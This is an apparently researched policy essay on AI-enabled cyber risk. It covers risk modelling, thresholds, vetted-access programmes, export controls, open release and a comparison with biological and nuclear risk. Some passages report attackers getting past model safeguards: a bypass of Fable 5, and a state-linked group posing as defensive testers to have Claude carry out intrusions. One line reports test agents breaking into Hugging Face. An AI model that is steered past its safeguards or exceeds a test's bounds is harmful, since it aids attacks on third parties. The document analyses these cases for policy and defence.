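There are no records of how many criminals would take up ransomware if AI made it easier, so analysts have to rely on informed guesses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by SaferAI, used such guesses to study ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

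Each expert started from the report's baseline without AI and estimated how every figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test task. The tasks ranged from easy to hard and came from the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each figure, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. There were ten figures with five tasks each, for a total of 50 sets of estimates. The experts discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated everything again.

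To combine the answers, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every input from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible annual losses. Drawing every value from the same expert matters because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage from each attack, and mixing experts would hide that link.

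The report covers nine kinds of attack, but human experts made estimates for only one. For all nine, the team also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five simulated experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. By these simulated estimates, the AI of autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine, most of all in phishing, and reduced it in state espionage and in ransomware against large firms. The team attributes the reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the skewed ones in the baseline, which lowered the average. The two reductions are therefore poor evidence that AI doesn't help those attackers.

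The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated one. Eight of the nine results come only from simulated experts, whose estimates were lower than the human ones in the only case where the two could be compared. The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

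The team sensibly advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It also modelled a future AI that could solve every task in both Cybench and BountyBench, and found much higher risk than from the models of the time. By July 2026, the best models could solve about 93% of Cybench, though they still found BountyBench hard. Anterola and colleagues had by then rejected Cybench as an indicator for this reason.

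Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each part of the attack, to make it harder for a company to manipulate the total estimate. Someone who estimates only the chance of getting into a network can't easily adjust it to keep the final figure under the limit.

### Harm that defenders prevent

Neither model accounts for the attacks that a release helps defenders prevent. Anterola and colleagues set that benefit to zero and say that it needs a parallel model. The SaferAI report multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. AI could lower those figures by helping defenders, but the experts estimated only its effect on attackers. The report presents its estimated increase in successful attacks as what to expect if defences do not improve.

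Anterola and colleagues test what would happen if defenders prevented some of the added harm from low-skill attacks. Preventing a quarter of it would lower the total for public access from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion, and preventing half would lower it to $43.1 billion. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion from more skilled attackers.

That test is too narrow, because a repaired flaw also stops criminals who have never used AI. The credit should apply to the whole of the harm, including the baseline. One way to write this is:

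net change = (1 − *d*) × (baseline + multiplier × added harm) − baseline

Here *d* is the share of all harm that defenders prevent with the access they have. Like the multiplier, it depends on the release condition. In the invented example, suppose that public access lets defenders prevent 25% of the harm. The model then still adds 0.75 × $450 million − $200 million = $137.5 million of harm a year. Vetted access gives the model to slightly fewer defenders, who prevent 20% of the harm, but to far fewer attackers. The result is 0.8 × $225 million − $200 million, or $20 million less harm a year than if nobody had the model. Without the credit for defensive use, the same release would appear to add $25 million of harm.

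On the figures from Anterola and colleagues, public access would break even if defenders prevented about 12% of all cybercrime losses, and vetted access would break even at 0.06%. The second figure is so low that releasing to vetted defenders would very likely reduce harm, provided the vetting works as well as they assume.

Nobody has measured *d*, though, and it would be easy to exaggerate. Project Glasswing's partners reported 129,000 flaws, but most flaws never lead to an attack, and a company that sells the model would be tempted to count each one as a disaster averted. The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit. A bank with a good security team gains from early access, while a small hospital might get only the extra attacks. Koessler and colleagues mention a precedent for handling this in US oil and gas facilities, which have to meet stricter risk limits for places such as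 schools and hospitals.

Koessler and colleagues would account for benefits outside the formula, by setting a higher tolerance for more useful technologies. That suits benefits such as new medicines, which can't be subtracted from ransomware losses. Prevented attacks are measured in the same unit as the harm, so they fit better in the formula. A regulator would have to make sure developers didn't count them in both the formula and the tolerance.

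### Drawing the line

With a tolerance and a formula, it is possible to derive a capability line. Suppose society tolerates $50 billion of added harm a year, which is 10% of the estimated baseline. On the inputs from Anterola and colleagues, the line for public release depends on how much of the added low-skill crime defenders prevent:

| Added low-skill harm prevented | Highest success rate allowed in the simulated attack |
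| --- | --- |
| None | About 0.3% |
| A quarter | About 42% |
| Half | About 83% |

Mythos Preview, at 60%, would exceed the threshold in the first two cases but not in the third, although the tolerance is $50 billion in all three. Supporters of the view want this result, and it avoids comparing each new model with the last one.

However, the table assumes that the baseline is exactly $500 billion, and the 90% interval includes both $100 billion and $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, if everything else scales with the baseline, every model exceeds the threshold, even one that never completes the simulated attack and even if defenders prevent half the added low-skill harm. At $100 billion, no model exceeds it, including one that succeeds every time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare or new disasters may give a very broad range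 instead of a clear threshold, and the same is true here for ordinary crime. The paper also recommends a margin of safety, but a margin wide enough to cover this range would prevent the public release of every model.

Stating the tolerance as a percentage would remove this problem, because the limit would grow with the baseline. Koessler and colleagues object to percentages because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of 10% more cybercrime would also permit ten times as much harm in dollars if the baseline were at the top of its range rather than the bottom.

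People would still have to agree on the number, and regulators disagree even after decades to think about it. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable likelihoods ranging from one in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Many industries set two limits. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Between the two, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, so a developer couldn't stop as soon as it got below the upper limit.

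*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that simplified risk scores could encourage people to settle the question too early. A single figure of $67.9 billion can have that effect. But the calculation behind it is useful even if the total is wrong, because it shows which guesses affect the decision. Changing the estimated chance that a nation-state attack succeeds hardly changes the total. The multiplier for vetted users determines whether a release to them stays within a $1 billion limit, and auditors could start to measure it by posing as customers and trying to gain access.

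## The case for restricting access

A public release gives the same model to a ransomware gang and to the company that writes a hospital's software. Supporters of restricted access therefore care most about giving defenders the strongest models first and keeping them from attackers for as long as possible. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to start restricting a model, but must decide separately who gets access.

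This strategy is called differential access. The developer must keep dangerous users out, and must also work out which defenders need the model and help them use it. Locking a strong model away from everyone would leave defenders exposed to any attacker who stole it or built something similar.

How tightly the developer should hold a model depends on how dangerous it is. Supporters would let anyone use a weak model, and might even publish its weights. They would limit a stronger one to vetted users and the most dangerous ones to a select few. Four example schemes show what this would require:

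| Scheme | Who benefits | What the developer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator for critical infrastructure | Many start-ups and security vendors, for example in the energy sector | Give early access and higher usage limits, with light identity checks |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Many independent researchers and academics | Block exploit writing for everyone else, check researchers' identities and log what they do |
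| Rapid response force | A small group of companies whose software very many people rely on | Bring the group together, monitor its use and keep members' secrets from each other |
| Attack testing as a service | Defenders who never touch the model | Attack their systems with their consent and report the weaknesses |

The last scheme suits a model too dangerous to share, but a power company would have to give the developer access to its most sensitive systems. The service could also cost too much for the organisations that need it most.

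Developers would choose defenders by how important they are to society and how securely they can handle the model, with stricter security requirements for stronger models. A small hospital that can't protect its own passwords would therefore not get a powerful hacking tool, however important the hospital is. These schemes would help it mostly through its suppliers.

### The programmes in use

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws, most resembles the rapid response force. It began with about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries and working in areas such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements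 before getting access. Anthropic picked organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Partners use the model to search their code, write patches and check new software before release. They can also have it simulate attacks. devtake, a technology site, reports that Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs from models of this class for 30 days to look for misuse.

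Organisations outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. George Liu, a user who applied in September, explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two models are identical except that Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations. One tier, Defense Access, covers work such as confirming flaws, analysing malware and responding to attacks, according to Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026). Interact sells intranet software to about 1,500 organisations and is very different from the companies Anthropic first chose, so access has widened.

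OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is closer to the scheme for researchers. Both individuals and organisations can apply, but approval is not automatic. OpenAI may ask applicants to describe their security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. It then weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could strengthen security for others.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for an exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a server runs a vulnerable version. If the user has been approved for trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

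A smaller group, subject to stricter verification and monitoring, gets models that OpenAI trained to be more permissive. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals in this group must turn on extra account protection, while organisations can instead attest that their staff use phishing-resistant logins. Even these users can't get help with requests that could support real-world harm.

Daybreak, OpenAI's newer programme, applies the same criteria. An administrator has to enable it for a particular person or project. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also switch on the reduced refusals, so an approved company doesn't automatically run everything with weaker safeguards.

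Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that, as a side effect of restricted access, security companies now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. The developers who grant that access may be vetting their own competitors, because they also sell security products, as Anthropic does with Claude Security.

### Eighteen days in June

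In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use its models. On 9 June the company had released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

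The department did not publish the letter, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the order's legal basis. The department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule meant to keep exports from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented because the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and three of its advisory opinions said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

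The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, gave Congress a broader reason. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said other departments had not reviewed it and didn't have to.

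Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same flaws. Several of them, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find everything Fable 5 had found, and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get for free.

The government reversed the order in two steps. A letter of 26 June let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that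 blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

Defenders abroad lost more access than American ones. In early June, Anthropic had agreed to give Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Anthropic then told ENISA it would not get the model, while two American firms, Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. By then, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

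The order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who defends important systems. It cut off a European security agency and some of the Anthropic staff who might have helped fix the safeguards.

### How long the lead lasts

Restricting access to a closed model delays attackers only until they can get something similar elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic had estimated that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that most assessments put China slightly less than a year away from having such models, if it doesn't have them already.

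A defender gets the full lead only if it has the model from the first day. Mythos Preview reached its first partners on 7 April, so a lead of four to seven months would have run out between 7 August and 7 November.

| Defender | Earliest access | Lead remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 4 to 7 months |
| The roughly 150 added partners | 2 June | About 2 to 5 months |
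| Claude Security customers | 21 August | None to 11 weeks |
| Interact Software | 28 October | None to 10 days |

The table slightly understates the later arrivals' advantage, because they got newer models with leads of their own. For example, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security customers could have their code scanned by Mythos 5. But most defenders still had little or no head start on what Mythos Preview could do. Even the eighteen-day shutdown in June took up between a twelfth and a seventh of the whole lead.

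A single figure for the lag also hides large differences between tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known browser flaws exploited far enough to run the attacker's code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
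| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Full network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was still far behind at writing difficult exploits, but it finished one in ten attacks on the simulated network only 15 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The test also ran the closed models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal who can't get vetted access, the gap between the free model and the closed ones is therefore smaller in practice than in the test.

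### Who has to wait

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand expected to need the tools.

Supporters can fairly reply that far more people than that benefit. When a partner repairs a widely used video library, everyone who installs the update is safer, including a clinic that has never heard of Glasswing. But nobody in the programme will find the forgotten file server in the clinic's basement or the mistake in its home-made booking system. Each patch also shows attackers where to look, so a clinic that installs updates late may be worse off for a while.

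CSIS names open-source developers, small and medium-sized businesses and local utilities as especially vulnerable. It wants Congress to pay for some of their repairs, and large companies to provide expertise and release some of the necessary tools as open source. Anthropic's August announcement included a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Maintainers are short of time as well as tools, so funding helps them in ways that access alone can't.

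Other countries also worry about losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the developer's home country can withdraw it within days. Under an executive order of 2 June, American developers can work with federal officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get a new model early. The arrangement is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can limit a model's spread if they don't cooperate. A foreign hospital may therefore have to satisfy both the developer and the US government to get access.

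Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic hardware and keep open-weight models in reserve. teiss, a security news site, reported that shortly after the shutdown G7 leaders discussed ways to give trusted allies access. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords still account for most successful break-ins, so for now a small hospital would probably gain more from routine maintenance than from Mythos 5.

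### Whether vetting keeps attackers out

There is little public evidence on how often attackers get through vetting, so the estimates of vetting's effect on harm rely on guesses. The Next Web noted in June that Anthropic had not explained in detail how it decides who gets access.

One well-documented case shows why developers need to check more than a user's stated purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group told Claude it was doing defensive security testing, and Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work of attacking about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Identity checks would stop some people who tell this lie, though perhaps not a government.

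Vetted partners can also cause trouble unintentionally. An attacker who can't pass the checks could steal a partner's login, bribe an employee or break into the partner's network. OpenAI's account rules address stolen logins. AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, lists a South Korean telecom company's access to the model as one reported reason for the June directive. SK Telecom denied having links to China. Evidently, a government may distrust a partner even if the developer has approved it.

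Monitoring is the second line of defence, but the most careful defenders may dislike it most because their prompts can contain unpatched flaws, network plans and customers' data. A developer's records of those prompts would be valuable to an attacker. These defenders will prefer developers that store less, so competition could weaken the monitoring.

Vetting also achieves nothing if the public version is easy to unlock. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so restricting access to Mythos 5 depends on Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, yet the government acted on a bypass three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic considers that bypass minor and says nobody had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expects that someone eventually will.

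### The case for wide release

In response to the June shutdown, advocates of open models argue that nobody can switch off a model running on a defender's own machines. The defender also doesn't have to send its secrets to a developer or wait for approval while attackers keep working.

Multiverse Computing (2026), a Spanish company that sells adapted versions of Chinese open-weight models, compares AI models to Linux. People all over the world write Linux, and critical infrastructure relies on it because anyone can inspect, test and control it. The company thinks customers should judge AI models the same way, whatever country they come from. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a programmer can read a line of Linux and see what it does, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. The test result the company cites measures political bias, so it doesn't help a hospital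 judge whether a model is secure.

Past attempts to contain software offer some support for wide release. When the US government restricted exports of the encryption program PGP, PGP's supporters printed the code on paper. AInauten notes that when governments restricted spyware, its sellers moved to countries with looser rules. A closed model is easier to contain than PGP was, because customers never receive a copy. But another developer can release an open model with similar abilities, and Moonshot AI has already made some progress toward doing so.

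Gadget Review's *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’* reports that the first 76 experts to sign the open letter in June thought the ban weakened defenders while attackers kept similar tools. They were probably right about the abilities in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 could match. But they were objecting to the loss of models that Anthropic had already filtered or restricted, not asking it to publish the weights.

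Attackers did not have similar tools for the most difficult exploits, since Kimi K3 couldn't turn any of the browser flaws into a full exploit. Publishing the weights of a closed model that could would have given that ability to every criminal group at the same time as every defender, and the developer could not have taken it back. A delay of a few months harms defenders less than such a release would, provided that the developer uses the time to give many more of them access.

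The argument for wide release is much stronger for abilities that open models already have. A hospital that can't get into Glasswing can run one of those models on its own servers and look for flaws today, and it has good reason to, because an attacker can use the same model against it.

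## How cyber risk differs from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

A hospital can use a hacking model to find and fix flaws in its own network, but a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus gives it no equally direct benefit. The case for letting cyber thresholds move as defences improve depends partly on this difference. If the difference is small, cyber may need the kind of fixed threshold that developers already use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

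### The threshold for biology

Developers' biological thresholds are more alike than their cyber thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the policies of six companies and finds slight variations on one idea. A model reaches the threshold when it makes people with little scientific training significantly more able to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat than they would be with their other resources alone.

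As worded in May 2025, Anthropic's threshold compared a model with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI's compared it with the tools of 2021. Amazon's used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. The Forum accepts that a baseline fixed to one year prevents the gradual rise that critics of adaptive thresholds fear, but worries that it will be too inflexible in the long run. The Forum leaves the choice open, so even in biology the industry hasn't settled whether thresholds should move.

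For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, several companies had a higher threshold for models that help experts, which cyber policies generally lack. Anthropic's threshold covered help to state weapons programmes with expert teams. OpenAI's also covered a model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a biological threat without human help.

The Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because a person also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore treats the threshold mainly as a trigger for more tests or safeguards. Developers have applied the threshold cautiously. Anthropic added safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had no definitive evidence of this (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). OpenAI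 did much the same that year. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not for new ones, and added protections for both.

### Whether the knowledge also produces the defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote about published research, before today's language models, but the same question applies to the knowledge a model contains.

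Knowledge of a software flaw does well on their criteria. A programmer who has it knows what to fix, and the fix is usually easy to write and removes the flaw completely. Hiding the knowledge also achieves less than it would in other fields, because someone else can often find the same flaw.

Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, where knowing how to build the weapon does little to help defenders. A blueprint for a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, doesn't help anyone design a better shelter. Defenders benefit from knowing how large the explosion would be and how radiation spreads, but they can learn that without knowing how to make a bomb.

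Biology falls between the two. Research on how a virus works can lead to a vaccine, in which case publishing the research may help defenders more than attackers. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV after decades of research.

However, many cyberattacks don't use a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people trust a familiar voice, which no patch can fix. Anterola and colleagues attribute more than half of the cost of cybercrime to phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks, which often begin by deceiving someone. That split is a guess, but it suggests that the favourable comparison with biology covers only part of cyber risk.

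### How fast a defence reaches everyone

The FreeBSD patch came out within a week, and copying it to another server cost almost nothing. Many programs install such updates automatically, and when a website's owner fixes a flaw, every visitor immediately gets the repaired version.

Vaccine makers had the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to inject them one person at a time. Vaccination also didn't always prevent infection, whereas properly patching a server removes the flaw.

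Some biological defences can be in place before anyone knows which germ to expect. Bengio and colleagues list cleaner indoor air, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and better outbreak detection. These resemble rewriting a program to remove a whole class of flaws. They take years to install, but a government that had installed them could reasonably tolerate somewhat more capable models, so adaptive thresholds are possible in biology.

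### Materials, laboratories and skilled hands

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno, an intern at the think tank CSIS, compares cyber, biological and nuclear risk by what an attacker would still lack after getting help from AI. In cyber, a model can supply nearly everything, because the whole operation happens on computers and the model can enter the commands itself. In biology, a model can explain a procedure, but the attacker still needs materials and a place to work. Nuclear weapons are by far the hardest, because a model can't supply enriched uranium or a factory.

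These physical needs give governments and companies extra places to stop an attack. Firms that make synthetic DNA, for instance, can check what customers order and who they are. CSIS complained in 2026 that an updated US framework for this screening was overdue. A later Homeland Security News Wire roundup lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on such orders, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. A hacker with a laptop and an open-weight model doesn't have to order anything that a supplier could refuse.

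Automation could weaken the laboratory barrier. In early 2026, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 protein experiments, which a robotic laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks carried out. But *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) explains that people chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the materials. This kind of automation reduces the need for laboratory skills, but it also adds a supplier that can check customers and turn them away.

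### A trial with 153 beginners

Until 2026, most of the evidence about AI help in biology came from written tests. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan if they used a leading model as well as the internet, but carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory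 on five tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three tasks, which was the main measure.

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

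So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given how few finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result, because each person had to succeed at all three tasks. For the same reason, modest help with each task can greatly increase the chance of completing all three. If each task has an independent 40% chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 6.4%. If AI raises the chance for each task to 50%, the chance of completing all three nearly doubles, to 12.5%.

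### What the trial can't show about current models

The models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and four new ones came out while it was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reports on the participants' conversations with the models. The researchers found that the models often gave wrong advice, so the participants' clumsiness at the bench was only part of the problem. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial could therefore have a different result, but nobody appears to have published one.

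Newer models still seem to struggle with laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria. This is a company's own small benchmark, with one attempt per task. Short hints also showed that the models often had knowledge they had failed to use, so a person who knew what to ask might get much more from them.

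Beginners may also get better at using the same model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that beginners with AI scored 28% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The comparison is rough because the models weren't all the same, but the beginners evidently didn't get everything the models could offer. This shortfall matters less in cyber, where a model can carry out its own advice.

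Even a high success rate in the trial wouldn't have shown that beginners can make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to carry out all the steps as one project. They also tested only beginners, although AI might add more danger by helping trained biologists.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that inexperience was never a reliable defence, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The paper relies on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than an experiment. The trial slightly supports its claim, since nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI.

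In a post by a member of the trial team, METR (2026) recommends a new trial about every six months. The team's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. METR adds that occasional trials are enough only when a developer can tighten a model's safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once it has released the weights.

### How many people need the capability

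Hundreds of thousands of defenders may need advanced security tools, but very few people need to know how to make the most dangerous viruses. For example, only two laboratories in the world are allowed to keep live smallpox virus, so a model that refused every detailed question about making it would inconvenience almost nobody.

A refusal that covered all of virology could also hinder medical research, since Bengio and colleagues point out that some of the abilities useful for making biological weapons are useful there too. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to help discover medicines and vaccines, and will also work to stop people from using AI to make weapons. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

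The contrast with cyber is therefore strongest for the final, dangerous details and much weaker for general laboratory skill. Access to specialised biological AI tools is also loosely controlled. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

### How much anyone can measure

Cybercrime is common enough that police and insurers have many cases to count. Successful biological attacks, by contrast, are "exceedingly rare", according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, partly because few people want to carry one out and those who do seldom have the expertise.

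Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are so rare that nobody would notice quickly if AI made them more likely. If a serious biological attack happened once every 50 years on average, the chance of a decade without one would be about 82%. If AI doubled that rate, the chance would still be about 67%, so a decade without an attack would be weak evidence that the rate hadn't changed. By contrast, the FBI would notice within months if reports of ordinary cybercrime doubled.

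Bengio and colleagues caution that a rise in recorded cyberattacks could come from AI or simply from better detection. Because the data are about ordinary crime, the worst cyberattacks are as hard to study as biological attacks.

Cyber risk is clearly easier to test, because researchers can let a model attempt an entire attack on a simulated network. They can't do the equivalent with a biological or chemical weapon. Even a study of how much AI helps someone make one could break national laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, so researchers test harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process. Someone arguing that a model is safe can then always point to a stage that nobody tested.

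This difference affects how long a developer must act on suspicion. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra within a month, while doubts about a biological threshold may never go away. But cyber tests carry their own risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one, and CSIS now argues that tests shouldn't fully reproduce the most sensitive real systems.

### The worst case

A virus that spreads from person to person can do far more damage than its maker could do directly. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs between 1519 and 1520. The epidemic was mostly not a deliberate attack, and the population had no immunity, but it shows how many people a single disease can kill. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city within minutes.

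The most serious cyber scenario described in any detail so far is GovAI's scenario of a week-long blackout in the United States. People would die indirectly, from losing heating, clean water and medical care. Like pathogens, computer worms spread by themselves, but technicians can wipe an infected computer and restore its files from a backup.

The worst cyberattack would probably kill fewer people than the worst pandemic, but the evidence isn't strong enough to be certain. A long power cut in winter could kill many people, and a chemical or radiological attack might kill only a few. CSIS points out that you can't judge how bad an attack would be from how hard it is to carry out. Cyberattacks may deserve strict limits because they are easy, even if a successful biological attack would be much worse.

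### Systems that nobody will patch

Many hospitals, factories and power stations have systems that nobody can patch, so comparing patches to vaccines can be falsely reassuring. A scanner may run on an operating system that its maker stopped supporting years ago, and the hospital may not be allowed to change the software itself. An industrial controller can stay in service for decades, and updating it may require shutting down the whole plant. Some devices have no way to receive updates, or their manufacturer no longer exists.

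Cyberattacks on hospitals already harm patients. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. In 2025, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a long wait for a blood test during a 2024 ransomware attack had contributed to a patient's death.

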